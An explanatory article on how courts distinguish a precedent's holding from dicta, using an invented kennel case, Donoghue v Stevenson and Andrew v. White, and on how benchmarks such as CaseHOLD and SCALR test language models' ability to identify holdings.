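# Can language models tell what a precedent holds?

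## How courts use earlier decisions

A precedent is a court decision that later courts treat as part of the law. In common law countries, such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, a judge deciding a point of law looks for earlier decisions on the same point, and may have to follow one even if she disagrees with it. Judges built much of contract and accident law case by case in this way. Lawyers therefore spend a good part of their time finding decisions, reading them and telling courts what rules they establish.

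Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of that reading and writing. Their best-known failure is fabricating citations to cases that do not exist. They also misstate authority, citing real cases for things those cases do not support. In 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with a brief that had both faults. The lawyer had cited one authority that does not exist and two real cases for more than their text supports, according to LawProse's *Sweat the Signals* (2026). Anyone with a legal database can discover the invented case in a minute, but catching the other two errors requires reading the opinions and working out what they settle.

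### Why earlier decisions bind, and whom

Lawyers call the practice of following precedent *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". In the UK Supreme Court case *Willers v Joyce*, Lord Neuberger (2016) gave the usual reason for it, which is that the law loses coherence, clarity and predictability unless junior courts accept the rulings of senior courts on points of law. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, adds the practical reason that nobody has to argue a decided question again, and parties who can foresee the result may settle out of court.

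A common law court must follow an earlier ruling even if it thinks the ruling is wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it. The ruling is part of the law because a court made it. Whether a court must follow a statement of law is therefore a separate question from whether the statement is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people deciding something for themselves do not usually feel bound by what they decided last time. They may treat the old decision as a sign of the right answer, but they drop it if they come to doubt it.

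The duty to follow earlier decisions applies mostly to those of higher courts. In the US federal system, trial judges follow the court of appeals for their region, or circuit, and both follow the Supreme Court. Each state also has its own courts, and its highest court is the final authority on that state's law. In England, according to Neuberger, circuit judges follow the High Court, the High Court follows the Court of Appeal, and the Court of Appeal follows the Supreme Court. Courts also tend to follow their own earlier decisions, some more strictly than others. The English Court of Appeal must do so with a few exceptions. For example, it may choose between two of its decisions that conflict. The UK Supreme Court may depart from its own decisions, and from those of the House of Lords, which it replaced in 2009, but it rarely does.

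A decision from a court outside the hierarchy is only persuasive, which means a judge may adopt its reasoning but doesn't have to. In *Willers*, a trial judge in London had before her a House of Lords decision and a newer, conflicting decision on the same point from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council. The Privy Council hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries and British territories. Most of its members on any appeal are UK Supreme Court justices, and it almost always applies the common law. Neuberger said that a judge in that position must still follow the House of Lords, because the Privy Council is not a court of England and Wales. He allowed one exception, for cases in which the Privy Council expressly directs English courts to treat its decision as English law.

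### What an opinion contains

Judges explain a decision in a written opinion, which in England is usually called a judgment. The opinion sets out the facts and the procedural history, meaning what happened to the case in lower courts. It identifies the issue, which is the disputed question of law, then gives the court's reasoning and its ruling on the issue. Finally, it states the judgment in the narrow sense, which is who wins and what happens to the lower court's decision.

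A court's holding is easily confused with the outcome of the case. *Reading and Briefing Cases* (2026), a set of law school slides from Loyola University New Orleans, teaches students to write them down separately. If the issue is phrased as a question, the holding is typically the answer, while "reversed" or "affirmed" is only the outcome. Many decisions have an outcome but set no precedent, because the parties disagreed only about the facts.

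When several judges hear a case together, they may not all sign one opinion. A judge who agrees with the result but has something to add, or would reach it for different reasons, can write a concurrence, and a judge who disagrees with the result can write a dissent. Both usually appear under the same case name as the court's opinion, so a search of the case also returns sentences from judges who disagreed with the result.

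### Holding and dictum in an invented case

*Harlow v. Pine Street Kennels* is an imaginary decision from the supreme court of an imaginary state, Westmark. Harlow paid a kennel to look after her dog for a week. A worker carelessly left a gate open, the dog ran into the road and a car hit it. Harlow sued for the vet's bill. The kennel relied on a notice on its office wall, which warned owners that they left animals at their own risk. Harlow had never seen the notice. The trial judge ruled for the kennel and Harlow appealed.

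The issue was whether such a notice frees a kennel from liability for its own carelessness when the customer has not seen it. The supreme court answered no, reasoning that a customer cannot agree to terms she does not know about. It reversed the trial judge and ordered the kennel to pay. One judge concurred on the ground that no wording should free a kennel from liability for carelessness. Another dissented and wrote that a notice in plain view binds every customer who walks past it.

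The holding is the legal rule or ruling that settled the dispute, and that later courts may have to follow. (English lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*.) Here it is roughly that a notice the customer has not seen does not protect a kennel from a claim for carelessness. Now suppose the court's opinion also contains this sentence:

> Had Harlow signed a written waiver, she would have no claim.

Harlow signed nothing, so the waiver sentence did not affect the outcome. It is a dictum (plural dicta), a statement that was not part of what decided the dispute. Leval, a US appeals judge, said in the 2006 lecture *Judging Under the Constitution* that a proposition of law is dictum if the judgment and the reasoning behind it would stay the same without it. Without the waiver sentence, Harlow still wins for the same reason. The sentence also tends to favour the kennel, which lost, so it can hardly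 explain why Harlow won. Courts differ over the exact test. Most require a holding to have been necessary to the outcome, as Tyler notes in a 2020 law review article, while a few count any express ruling on an issue in the case as a holding.

The waiver sentence may well be true. Suppose that ten years later the same court hears a case about a signed waiver and rules as it had predicted. Westmark's trial judges must then follow the later case. Before that ruling, they had no duty to follow the waiver sentence, even though it was a correct statement about kennels and liability from the highest court in their state.

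The sentence does not bind from the start because judges look carefully into the question in front of them but seldom work out how their remarks would bear on other cases, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). Leval discusses an example with the same structure as *Harlow*, in which a court rules that facts A, B and C establish a claim and adds that there would be no claim if D were also present. The warning is useful because it stops later readers from taking the ruling too broadly. But the facts of a real dispute may differ a little from D in a way the court had not thought of. In Westmark, for example, a clerk might push a waiver in tiny print across the counter while the customer is holding a struggling dog.

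Dicta still influence judges. As a trial judge, Leval scrupulously followed an appeals court's advice on how to handle notes from juries. The opinion's author later described much of that advice as dicta. Leval complained that nothing in the opinion marked it as advice, so trial judges took it for a rule. The wording of an opinion is a poor guide to which statements are holdings. Leval quotes another judge, Henry Friendly, who wrote that nobody can turn dictum into decision "by waving a wand and uttering the word 'hold.'" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments very rarely identify their own *ratio*, and even when a court does state one, its exact words do not bind later courts. Readers have to construct the holding from the opinion as a whole.

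### How lawyers cite a case

A lawyer who makes a legal claim in a brief normally follows it with a citation. The specific claim is the proposition, and the citation points to the case that is supposed to back it. Sprigman and Romig (2023), in *The Indigo Book*, a free manual of US legal citation, list the parts of a full citation in order. On that pattern, a citation to *Harlow* might read:

> Harlow v. Pine Street Kennels, 52 Cent. Rep. 310, 314 (Westmark 2015)

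The case name comes first. "Cent. Rep." is short for Central Reporter, an imaginary reporter, which is a series of volumes that prints decisions. The decision starts on page 310 of volume 52. The number 314 is the pinpoint, the page where the reader should find the supporting passage. The brackets give the court and the year; a state's name on its own means that state's highest court.

A writer can add an explanatory parenthetical, a short note on what the case decided. Sprigman and Romig give the example of a California decision with a note that begins "holding that police have probable cause to detain someone" and goes on to describe a person riding a bike at 3 a.m. with an axe. A writer who uses "holding" is making a claim about what the court decided, and that claim can be false even when the case exists, the page number is right and the quoted words are there. A similar note can show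 that the cited words come from a dissent.

Signals are words placed before the citation to show how the case relates to the proposition. The Tarlton Law Library's *Bluebook Legal Citation*, a guide to the most widely used American citation rules, explains the main ones:

- No signal: the case directly states the proposition, or is the source of a quotation or of a reference in the text.
- *See*: the case clearly supports the proposition, but the reader has to take a step of inference.
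- *Cf.*: the case supports it by analogy.
- *Contra*: the case directly states the opposite.
- *But see*: the case clearly supports the opposite.

A lawyer could cite *Harlow* with no signal for the rule about unseen notices. The claim that a kennel cannot rely on a notice in a language its customer does not read would need *see*, because the court did not discuss languages and the reader has to extend its reasoning. After a sentence claiming that an unseen notice protects a kennel, the lawyer would cite the case with *contra*. The Tarlton guide calls *see* probably the most used "(and abused)" signal, and LawProse treats using the wrong signal as a less serious fault of the same kind as inventing a case, since both misrepresent the authority.

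### Three questions about any cited case

The table lists six propositions that a lawyer might cite *Harlow* for in a Westmark trial court. For each one, it shows whether *Harlow* discusses the subject, whether it supports the proposition (its text establishes that particular claim), and whether that support is binding (the court must follow it).

| Proposition | Discusses the subject? | Supports the proposition? | Binding force? |
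|---|---|---|---|
| A notice the customer has not seen does not protect a careless kennel. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer who signs a waiver has no claim. | Yes | Yes | No, it is dictum |
| *Harlow* held that a customer who signs a waiver has no claim. | Yes | No, the court held nothing about signed waivers | None |
| A notice in plain view binds every customer. | Yes | No, only the dissent takes that view | None |
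| A kennel must pay for any injury to a dog in its care, careless or not. | Yes | No | None |
| A kennel needs a licence from the city. | No | No | None |

The second and third propositions differ by a few words. A lawyer can cite *Harlow* for the statement that a signed waiver defeats the claim, because the opinion contains a sentence to that effect, but should add that the sentence is dictum. Writing that *Harlow* held this misstates the case, even though the lawyer can quote the sentence, with the correct page, as apparent proof.

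A decision's binding force can also change while its text stays the same. In a neighbouring state, *Harlow* would still fully support the first proposition, but it would not bind the courts, because Westmark's supreme court does not sit above them. If Westmark's supreme court later overruled *Harlow*, the decision would still fully support the proposition but would no longer bind courts in Westmark either. A Westmark judge who accepts the holding may also distinguish the case, which means declining to apply it because the new facts differ in a legally relevant way.

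Five of the six propositions have the same answer in the first column. They share vocabulary with the opinion, and the one about plain view might match a sentence of the dissent word for word. A program that only measured how closely a claim resembles the text of a case would correctly reject the licence claim but do badly on the rest. So if the wrong answers in a test of a language model all come from cases about other subjects, the model can score well just by recognising the subject.

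### How models answer, and two measures of error

A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If a user asks about a case without supplying any documents, the model relies on what it learned in training and may produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. If the user pastes in the opinion, the main danger becomes misreading it. With search, software first picks out documents or passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. This helps only to the extent that the software selects the right material. It might return the page with the waiver sentence and miss the page showing that Harlow signed nothing. Even for the same model, a result from one of these set-ups is weak evidence of how it would perform in the other two.

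Researchers also test models, and tools built on them, as checkers that flag bad citations. A checker's recall is the share of bad citations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good citations that it flags. For example, if a checker flags 15 of 20 bad citations and 8 of 80 good ones, its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 10%. Either measure alone can mislead, since a checker that flags every citation has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

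How often a warning is correct also depends on the share of citations that are bad. If only 20 of 1,000 citations are bad, the same checker, at the same rates, flags 15 bad ones and 98 good ones. Nearly nine in ten of those 113 warnings are false alarms.

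## How lawyers separate a holding from dicta

In *Harlow*, the ruling on unseen notices was the holding and the sentence about signed waivers was dictum, and few lawyers would dispute either label. Other statements are harder to classify. Scholars have proposed explicit tests since the 1890s, but American courts have never settled on one. The main tests classify the easy statements the same way but differ on predictable kinds of hard ones.

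### Reversing the statement

Eugene Wambaugh's *The Study of Cases*, a book for students, gives a three-step test for separating a holding from dicta. The reader writes down a proposition of law that the case might stand for, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed version. If it could, the original proposition was unnecessary to the decision and is dictum. *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2005) reprints the test and then criticises it.

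The test works well on *Harlow*. The supposed proposition is that a notice the customer has not seen does not protect a careless kennel. If the court had believed the reverse, that such a notice does protect the kennel, it would have ruled against Harlow, so the original proposition was necessary to the decision. The reverse of the waiver sentence is that Harlow would still have had a claim if she had signed a waiver. She signed nothing and wins either way, so the waiver sentence is dictum.

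Wambaugh's test has a problem when a court gives two reasons that would each decide the case. Suppose the Westmark judges had ruled for Harlow because she never saw the notice, and had added that the notice mentioned only illness and so did not cover a dog that escaped. If either reason were reversed, she would still win on the other. The test therefore makes both reasons dicta, and the court holds less because it gave an extra reason.

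When a decision rests on two or more grounds, courts do not treat any of them as mere dictum, a rule the US Supreme Court stated in *Woods v. Interstate Realty*. In *United States v. Johnson* (2001), federal appeals judge Tashima relied on the common dictionary definition of dictum as a statement unnecessary to the decision. Judge Kozinski answered that this definition would make both of two alternative grounds dicta, since removing either leaves the result standing. He preferred to ask whether the court had undeniably decided the issue, leaving out remarks made casually or in passing. Abramowicz and Stearns think his test counts too much as holding, because judges could make binding law on any question by writing about it carefully. Wambaugh himself allowed that a case with several grounds has some authority on each, though not authority of the strongest sort.

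Broad rules cause a different problem, because they can be reversed in more than one way. Suppose the court had written that an unseen notice protects no business. One reversal is that an unseen notice protects some businesses. Kennels might not be among them, so Harlow could still win, and the broad rule looks like dictum. Another reversal is that an unseen notice protects every business. Harlow then loses, and the broad rule looks necessary. Wambaugh's instructions do not specify which reversal to use.

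Abramowicz and Stearns use *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996) to argue that a rule can be a holding even if the court didn't need it to reach the result. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down a law school's admissions programme. Two of the three judges ruled that a university could not use race at all to pursue a diverse student body, while the third would have struck the programme down on a narrower ground. The majority didn't need its broad rule, but Abramowicz and Stearns have no doubt that it was the court's holding. They add that if a rule became dictum whenever a court could have given a narrower reason, a law professor could turn a Supreme Court holding into dictum just by thinking of one.

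### Picking out the facts that mattered

Arthur Goodhart defined the holding differently in his 1930 article "Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case". He thought that judges make law by choosing which facts are material, and that a case holds that whenever those facts occur again, the same result follows. To identify the material facts, readers should start by presuming that facts about person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that the rest are material. A judge can override either presumption by treating a fact differently in the opinion.

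In *Harlow*, the owner's name, the year, the street and the size of the vet's bill drop out at once. The dog's breed is a fact about kind, so it goes too. Four facts are left:

- A customer paid a business to look after her animal.
- A worker's carelessness led to the injury.
- The business relied on a notice.
- The customer had not seen the notice.

The holding is that a customer in that position wins. The sentence about waivers is dictum, because nobody in the case signed one.

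Dropping a fact makes the rule broader. Without the payment, for example, the rule would also cover a neighbour who minds the dog as a favour and has pinned a notice in the hall. A reader who is unsure whether each of the four facts is material has 16 candidate rules (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The court's reasoning eliminates some of these, because the court plainly relied on Harlow not having seen the notice. The reasoning is less helpful on the payment, which the judges had no reason to discuss.

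Goodhart did not share Wambaugh's difficulty with alternative grounds and wrote that neither ground is dictum. Abramowicz and Stearns agree but complain that his method does not explain why. The method identifies the material facts, but in such a case two sets of facts each lead to the same result, and the method has no rule for handling the duplication.

### From a snail to a neighbour

People who agree that a fact is material may still describe it differently. The legal scholar Julius Stone made this objection in 1959, using *Donoghue v Stevenson* as his example. May Donoghue's friend bought her ginger beer in an opaque glass bottle at a café. Donoghue had drunk some when, she said, the remains of a snail came out of the bottle, and she fell ill. Her friend had paid, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone and sued the manufacturer for negligence. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled by three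 to two that she had a claim in law if she could prove her facts, but the case never went to trial, so no court found that there had been a snail.

Each of the rules below fits those facts and that result:

1. A maker of ginger beer must take care to keep snails out of opaque bottles.
2. A maker of food or drink must take care to keep harmful things out of sealed containers.
3. A manufacturer must take care that its products do not injure consumers, if nobody is likely to inspect them on the way.
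4. Anyone who works on an object must take care that it does not injure the people who will use it.
5. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning the people they ought to foresee harming.

The snail is a material fact under all five rules. Under the first it matters as a snail, under the second as something harmful in a drink, and under the fifth as one of many ways to hurt somebody. Goodhart's presumptions don't determine how generally to describe it. If a reader can describe the harmful thing, the product, the defendant and the injury at four levels of generality each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, possible rules. Most of them are silly, but the facts and the result alone don't rule them out.

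The opinions rule out some of the possible rules, such as one about snails. But Lord Atkin, in the best-known of the majority speeches, stated versions of both the third rule and the fifth. The third is close to what the case required. He offered the fifth, now famous as the neighbour principle, as the general idea behind the particular duties that courts had already recognised.

Later judges had to decide how broadly to apply it. In 1935 the Privy Council applied *Donoghue* to woollen underwear that contained a leftover chemical, which ended any suggestion that the rule covered only food and drink. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) the House of Lords relied on the neighbour principle in a case that involved no product. Young offenders had damaged a yacht while their guards slept. Lord Hope later remarked that "the modern law of negligence was created by" *Donoghue*, as quoted in a speech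 published by the Supreme Court of Western Australia (2014). English judges have since moved away from treating the fifth rule as a test that settles every case. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court said that courts should develop the law step by step, by analogy with established duties.

In 1933, a lawyer could have confidently stated the third rule as the holding of *Donoghue*. A lawyer who stated the fifth rule would have been making a fairly good prediction.

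Brian Simpson, an English legal historian, also objected to Goodhart's method, arguing that facts become material because the judge applies a rule that makes them so. A reader therefore has to know the rule, which is what she is looking for, before she can pick out the material facts. Simpson thought that no single formula would find the holding of every case, and compared the search to the many "ways of finding a lost cat". Goodhart replied that he had never promised certainty and that no method could make all precedents determinate. Lücke, who defended Goodhart in 1989, conceded that both "material" and "facts" are ambiguous. He proposed that "facts" should mean the actual events of the case, which later judges compare with new events by analogy, and that "material" should mean important for justifying the decision. Under this proposal, nobody has to choose among the five rules in advance,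 but the disagreement moves to the next case, where judges have to decide whether a product such as underwear is similar enough to ginger beer.

### Following the court's path

A judge gets from the facts to the judgment by a series of steps, and often other paths would have led to the same judgment. Abramowicz and Stearns define the holding as the propositions along the court's chosen path, or paths, that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. They count everything else as dicta.

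The rule about unseen notices in *Harlow* meets all three conditions. The court decided it, Harlow had not seen the notice, and the rule led to her winning. The waiver sentence fails the second condition because it concerns a waiver that did not exist, and the third because it played no part in reaching the judgment. If the court had also found that the notice covered only illness, that would be another path from the same facts to the same result, and both reasons would be holdings. The broad rule about all businesses would also be a holding if the court had actually decided the case at that level of generality.

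Whether a court "actually decided" a point depends on more than what the opinion states. If a judge assumes a point for the sake of argument and rules on something else, the assumption is not a holding. Nor is a point that the court overlooked, even if the result makes no sense without it. But some holdings are implied. If the court must have taken a step that it never spelled out, Abramowicz and Stearns tell lower courts to read in at least the narrowest proposition that makes the opinion consistent.

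Abramowicz and Stearns argue that a finding can be a holding even if it favors the side that loses. A court normally has to decide whether a plaintiff is entitled to sue before it decides whether her claim is any good. If it finds that she is entitled to sue and then rejects her claim, they still count the first finding as a holding, because the court had to settle that question to reach its judgment.

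Their own definition runs into difficulty here, as they show with *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The medical school at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for applicants from certain minorities. Allan Bakke, a rejected white applicant, sued. Justice Powell applied strict scrutiny, under which a public university could use race only for a compelling purpose and only by narrowly tailored means. He found that a diverse student body was a compelling purpose but that the quota was not narrowly tailored to it, so the school lost.

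Was the finding about diversity a holding? It favoured the school, and Powell could have skipped it and gone straight to the quota. If strict scrutiny requires a judge to settle the purpose before the means, the finding was a step on the path. If a judge may take the two parts in any order, it was a detour. Abramowicz and Stearns choose the second reading and call the finding dictum, but they admit that the choice is subjective. (The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so universities no longer depend on the answer.)

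Abramowicz and Stearns also accept some holdings that surprise people. Suppose the Westmark court had written: "A kennel escapes liability for carelessness if, and only if, the customer has signed a waiver. Harlow signed none, so she wins." The "only if" half decides the case. The "if" half restates the old waiver sentence, and both Wambaugh and Goodhart would still call it dictum. Abramowicz and Stearns treat an "if and only if" rule as a unit, so for them the "if" half is now part of the holding, even though the court has said nothing new about customers who sign waivers and has only made the statement part of the test it applied.

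### When no reasoning has a majority

All of these methods assume that there is one opinion to read, but sometimes most of the judges agree on who wins and no majority agrees on why. The US Supreme Court gave lower courts a rule for such cases in *Marks v. United States* (1977). When no reasoning has the support of five justices, the holding is the position of those who agreed with the result "on the narrowest grounds". *Marks* concerned a prosecution for conduct that took place when a 1966 decision was the latest guide to obscenity law, so the Court had to determine what that decision had held. In 1966, the Court had reversed a ruling that the novel *Fanny Hill* was obscene. Three justices thought a book could be obscene only if it was utterly without social value, and two others thought the government could not suppress obscene books at all. Under the *Marks* rule, the view of the three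 was the holding.

The *Marks* rule works when accepting the broader ground means accepting the narrower one too. Suppose that Westmark follows *Marks* and that five judges heard *Harlow*, with two dissenting. Two judges rule for Harlow because she had not seen the notice, and a third because no wording could ever protect a careless kennel. The third judge must also accept that an unseen notice fails, so three judges support that narrower ground, and it is the holding.

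Suppose the third judge instead rules for Harlow because the kennel had no city licence and therefore could not rely on its own terms. A licensed kennel with an unseen notice would lose only on the first ground, and an unlicensed kennel whose customer read the notice would lose only on the second. Neither ground contains the other, so "narrowest" has no clear meaning. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said in *King v. Palmer* (1991) that the *Marks* rule works only where one opinion is a logical subset of the others.

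*Bakke* was a fractured case too. Four justices thought that a federal statute barred any use of race in admissions. Another four would have upheld the Davis programme. Powell supplied the fifth vote both for admitting Bakke and for allowing universities to consider race in some way. Abramowicz and Stearns think that his opinion was clearly the narrowest on both points and that *Marks* was not difficult to apply. But they report that federal appeals courts disagreed about applying *Marks* to *Bakke*. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2000, while the Fifth Circuit in 2000 and the Eleventh in 2001 refused. *Bakke* was one of the best-known cases in the country, yet lawyers still could not say with certainty what it had held when the Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2003, 25 years later. The Court agreed with Powell's reasoning about diversity and left the *Marks* question open.

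### A disputed sentence in a death penalty case

*Andrew v. White* (2025) shows how much can depend on whether a statement is a holding or dicta. An Oklahoma jury convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. The state had spent a good deal of time at trial on her sex life and her failings as a wife and mother, and later conceded that much of this evidence was irrelevant. Andrew asked the federal courts to intervene, arguing that the evidence had made the trial unfair. A 1996 statute allows them to do so only in limited circumstances, including when the state courts unreasonably applied "clearly established" federal law. The Supreme Court has read "clearly established" law to mean its own holdings, not its dicta.

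Andrew relied on a sentence in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). The question in *Payne* was whether the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, banned all evidence about a murder's effect on the victim's family when a jury was considering a death sentence. The Court ruled that it did not. It added that if evidence is "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair" (quoted by Team Evidence, a website on evidence law), the defendant can get relief under the due process clause. The Tenth Circuit rejected Andrew's claim because it thought no Supreme Court holding established such a general rule.

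The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Andrew v. White*. Law360's *High Court Ruling On Sexist Prosecution Has Broad Impact* reports that the unsigned opinion counts a principle as a holding whenever the Court has relied on it to reach a decision. According to *Docket 23-6573*, an unofficial summary of the case, the majority reasoned that the Court in *Payne* had relied on due process in this way, because it lifted the ban partly on the ground that due process would still protect defendants from the worst evidence. Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. The ruling left Andrew's conviction in place and sent the case back for the Tenth Circuit to decide whether the Oklahoma courts had applied the principle unreasonably.

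The older tests mostly favour the Tenth Circuit. On Wambaugh's test the sentence is dictum, because if it were reversed, so that due process gave no relief from unfair evidence, the Court in *Payne* could still have found that the Eighth Amendment contained no blanket ban. Goodhart's test supports the same conclusion, because the Court did not find that the evidence against Payne had made his trial unfair. The sentence also resembles the waiver sentence in *Harlow*, since it describes a situation that had not arisen and helps the side that lost.

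But the Westmark court gave no sign that its remark about waivers was a reason for ruling in Harlow's favour, whereas in *Payne*, on the majority's reading, the remaining safeguard was one reason the Court felt able to remove the ban. Whether the safeguard was on the path to the judgment, in Abramowicz and Stearns's sense, depends on how much weight the reader thinks it carried. The majority's definition also came in a case about the 1996 statute, and courts may or may not adopt it elsewhere.

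### Do later courts decide what a case held?

Some lawyers would say that the Supreme Court decided in 2025 what *Payne* had held, rather than discovering it. The legal realists, a group of mostly American scholars active from the 1920s, stressed how much freedom judges have in handling precedents. Karl Llewellyn, one of the best known, told law students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that judges have two respectable ways of reading an earlier case. A judge who dislikes the case can confine it closely to its facts, while one who likes it can apply its broadest language to facts that the earlier court never considered. Nothing in the earlier case determines which method the judge should use. Llewellyn saw little value in Goodhart's search for a single answer.

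There is good evidence for this view. Michael Dorf, in a 1994 article that Abramowicz and Stearns discuss, traced a line of Supreme Court cases on when the president may dismiss officials. The Court had clearly said that Congress could not protect officials who did purely executive work from dismissal. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it upheld such protection for a prosecutor whose work was purely executive, and replaced the clear line with a balancing test, which it called its "present considered view". Dorf complained that judges escape inconvenient precedents by reading their holdings too narrowly. Rereading itself troubles Abramowicz and Stearns less, because a later judge can see the facts of both cases and may understand what the rule should be better than the earlier judge, who saw only one.

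Lawyers think a case stands for more than its facts and its result. If it didn't, any theory that fitted the results would be as good as the court's own, and whichever professor best explained a line of cases would be stating the law. But judges pay close attention to the words of earlier opinions and go to some trouble to explain departures from them.

Law reports also make holdings look harder to identify than they usually are. People rarely pay lawyers to argue about a point that an earlier case plainly settles, and the Supreme Court picks its cases partly for their difficulty. Abramowicz and Stearns observe that judges and scholars usually agree about whether a given statement is a holding, even without a shared theory of why. They divided Powell's opinion in *Bakke*, a case they describe as unusually difficult, into ten propositions. Under their definition, only the propositions connected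 with his comparison between the Davis quota and a more flexible plan at Harvard remained difficult. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision that the Court has since overruled, was easier to sort, despite the controversy around it.

### What this means for an answer key

Testing whether a language model can identify a holding requires an answer key that marks some answers wrong. The table gives the likely result of each test for five statements that the Westmark court might have made.

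| Statement by the court | Wambaugh | Goodhart | Abramowicz and Stearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseen notice does not protect a careless kennel (the only ground). | Holding | Holding | Holding |
| Had Harlow signed a waiver, she would have no claim. | Dictum | Dictum | Dictum |
| An unseen notice does not protect a careless kennel (one of two sufficient grounds). | Dictum, with some authority | Holding | Holding |
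| An unseen notice protects no business of any kind. | Depends how the reader reverses it | Depends how the reader describes the facts | Holding, if the court decided the case at that level |
| A signed waiver defeats the claim (half of an "if and only if" rule). | Dictum | Dictum | Holding |

The answer key can give definite answers for the first two rows. It can also mark many answers as definitely wrong, such as a rule that appears only in the dissent, a rule that would have made the other side win, or a claim that *Donoghue* concerned only snails. A model that gets these wrong has misread the case under any theory of precedent.

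American courts generally treat alternative grounds as holdings, so an answer key can do the same if the question specifies which country's practice applies. Competent lawyers can disagree, even after reading the full opinion, about "if and only if" rules, findings that favoured the losing side, and fractured decisions without a clear narrowest ground. A fair test would leave such items out, accept more than one answer, or give the model a definition to apply.

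Breadth matters most when the model has to write the holding in its own words. For *Donoghue*, the third rule is a good answer. The second is a little narrow but correct, and an examiner who marks it wrong because the key contains the third is enforcing a preference about breadth. Several wordings may be right, so the key should set limits on breadth at both ends. An answer is too narrow if it depends on a fact that the court plainly thought irrelevant, and too broad if it covers cases that the court said it was not deciding.

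The answer key also needs a date. In 2024, a lawyer following Tenth Circuit precedent would have said that the due process sentence in *Payne* was not a holding of the kind Andrew needed. Since a decision in January 2025, the correct answer has been that it is. A model that gives the older answer may have interpreted *Payne* correctly and only lack information about the later decision.

Disputed items also change what a high score means. Suppose a test has 100 statements to classify as holding or dictum, and lawyers agree on 80 of them but split evenly on the other 20. If one good lawyer writes the answer key, an equally good lawyer will match it on all of the 80 and, on average, half of the 20, for a score of about 90. A model that scores 90 may therefore classify the statements as well as the lawyer who wrote the key, and one that scores 98 has probably learned some of that lawyer's habits.

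## Choosing a cited case's holding from a list

Lawyers would need a very long time to write an answer key for thousands of decisions, but judges have already written many short statements of holdings in the explanatory parentheticals after their citations. In *Assessing Self-Supervised Learning for Law and the CaseHOLD Dataset*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) turned these into CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They wanted to know when it helps to train a model specifically on legal text, and suspected that existing legal tests were too easy to show any benefit. Other researchers have since used CaseHOLD to measure how well language models identify holdings.

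### How a citation becomes a question

Each CaseHOLD question is an excerpt from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the parenthetical describing that case's holding left blank. The model has to pick which of five candidate holdings belongs in the blank. One is the parenthetical the court wrote. The other four are real parentheticals about other cases, worded similarly to the right answer.

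Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, reprints a question about searches at sea. In the excerpt, a court explains that the Coast Guard may stop an American vessel for a document and safety inspection without a warrant or any suspicion. The Coast Guard may also make a more intrusive search if it has reasonable suspicion, and for this point the court cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*, an appeals court decision from 1986. The blank comes next. In shortened form, the candidates are:

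- A: The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures applies to a forfeiture statute.
- B: The ban also applies to the states, so state courts can no longer use evidence that officials seized in violation of it.
- C: Satellite monitoring does not violate a defendant's right to be free from unreasonable searches.
- D: A reasonable suspicion requirement for searches on the high seas is compatible with the Fourth Amendment.
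- E: Prison inmates are still protected from unreasonable strip searches after an earlier decision called *Hudson*.

The answer is D, and all eight models that Arvin tested chose it. Every candidate concerns searches, but only D mentions the sea or reasonable suspicion, both of which come up just before the blank. Someone who has never heard of *Wright-Barker* can answer correctly by reading the excerpt carefully.

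Other questions are messier. In one about telephone charges, the text of one candidate is only that "the doctrine" does not apply "in such circumstances", and the text of another is that the court held "the same" for some other plaintiffs. Neither makes sense without the opinion it came from. The models gave three different answers. Amazon's Nova Pro's explanation was that its choice "addresses a relevant doctrine in a manner consistent with the input text". That suggests the candidate is on the right subject, but it doesn't show that the cited court held this.

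### Matching a holding to the question the court took up

SCALR, a smaller test with 571 questions, gives the model the question presented instead of a citing passage. This is the legal question that the US Supreme Court agreed to decide in a case, and the model picks the holding that answers it. According to Hazy Research's *scalr*, a Stanford group's description of the test, the builders took cases from the 2001 term onwards in which the Court had agreed to decide exactly one question. For each case's holding, they used the longest parenthetical by a later judge that began "holding that". For the wrong options, they chose the holdings from other Supreme Court cases that were closest in wording to the question.

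In the sample item, the question is whether federal arbitration law overrides state rules that allow an arbitration agreement to be enforced only if class-wide procedures are available. All five options concern arbitration, and one is that federal law overrode a California rule of this kind. A simple program that compared words scored 27.9% on SCALR, where guessing would give 20%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 81.4%. People scored 86.0%, but on only 50 questions, so the true human figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

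### Model size and invented case names

Arvin ran the full CaseHOLD test set of 5,314 questions on eight models from Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, all released in 2024. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-4o scored highest, with a macro F1 of 0.744, and Nova Pro scored 0.720. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the five answer positions. On this test it nearly equals the share of correct answers, so GPT-4o got about 74% right.

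All eight models agreed on 2,165 of the questions, and their shared answer was correct 92.1% of the time. On questions where they gave three different answers, average accuracy was 40.4%. Of the 2,165 questions where all eight agreed, they were wrong on about 170. Perhaps a phrase in the excerpt misled them all, or perhaps the answer key is doubtful for some of those questions.

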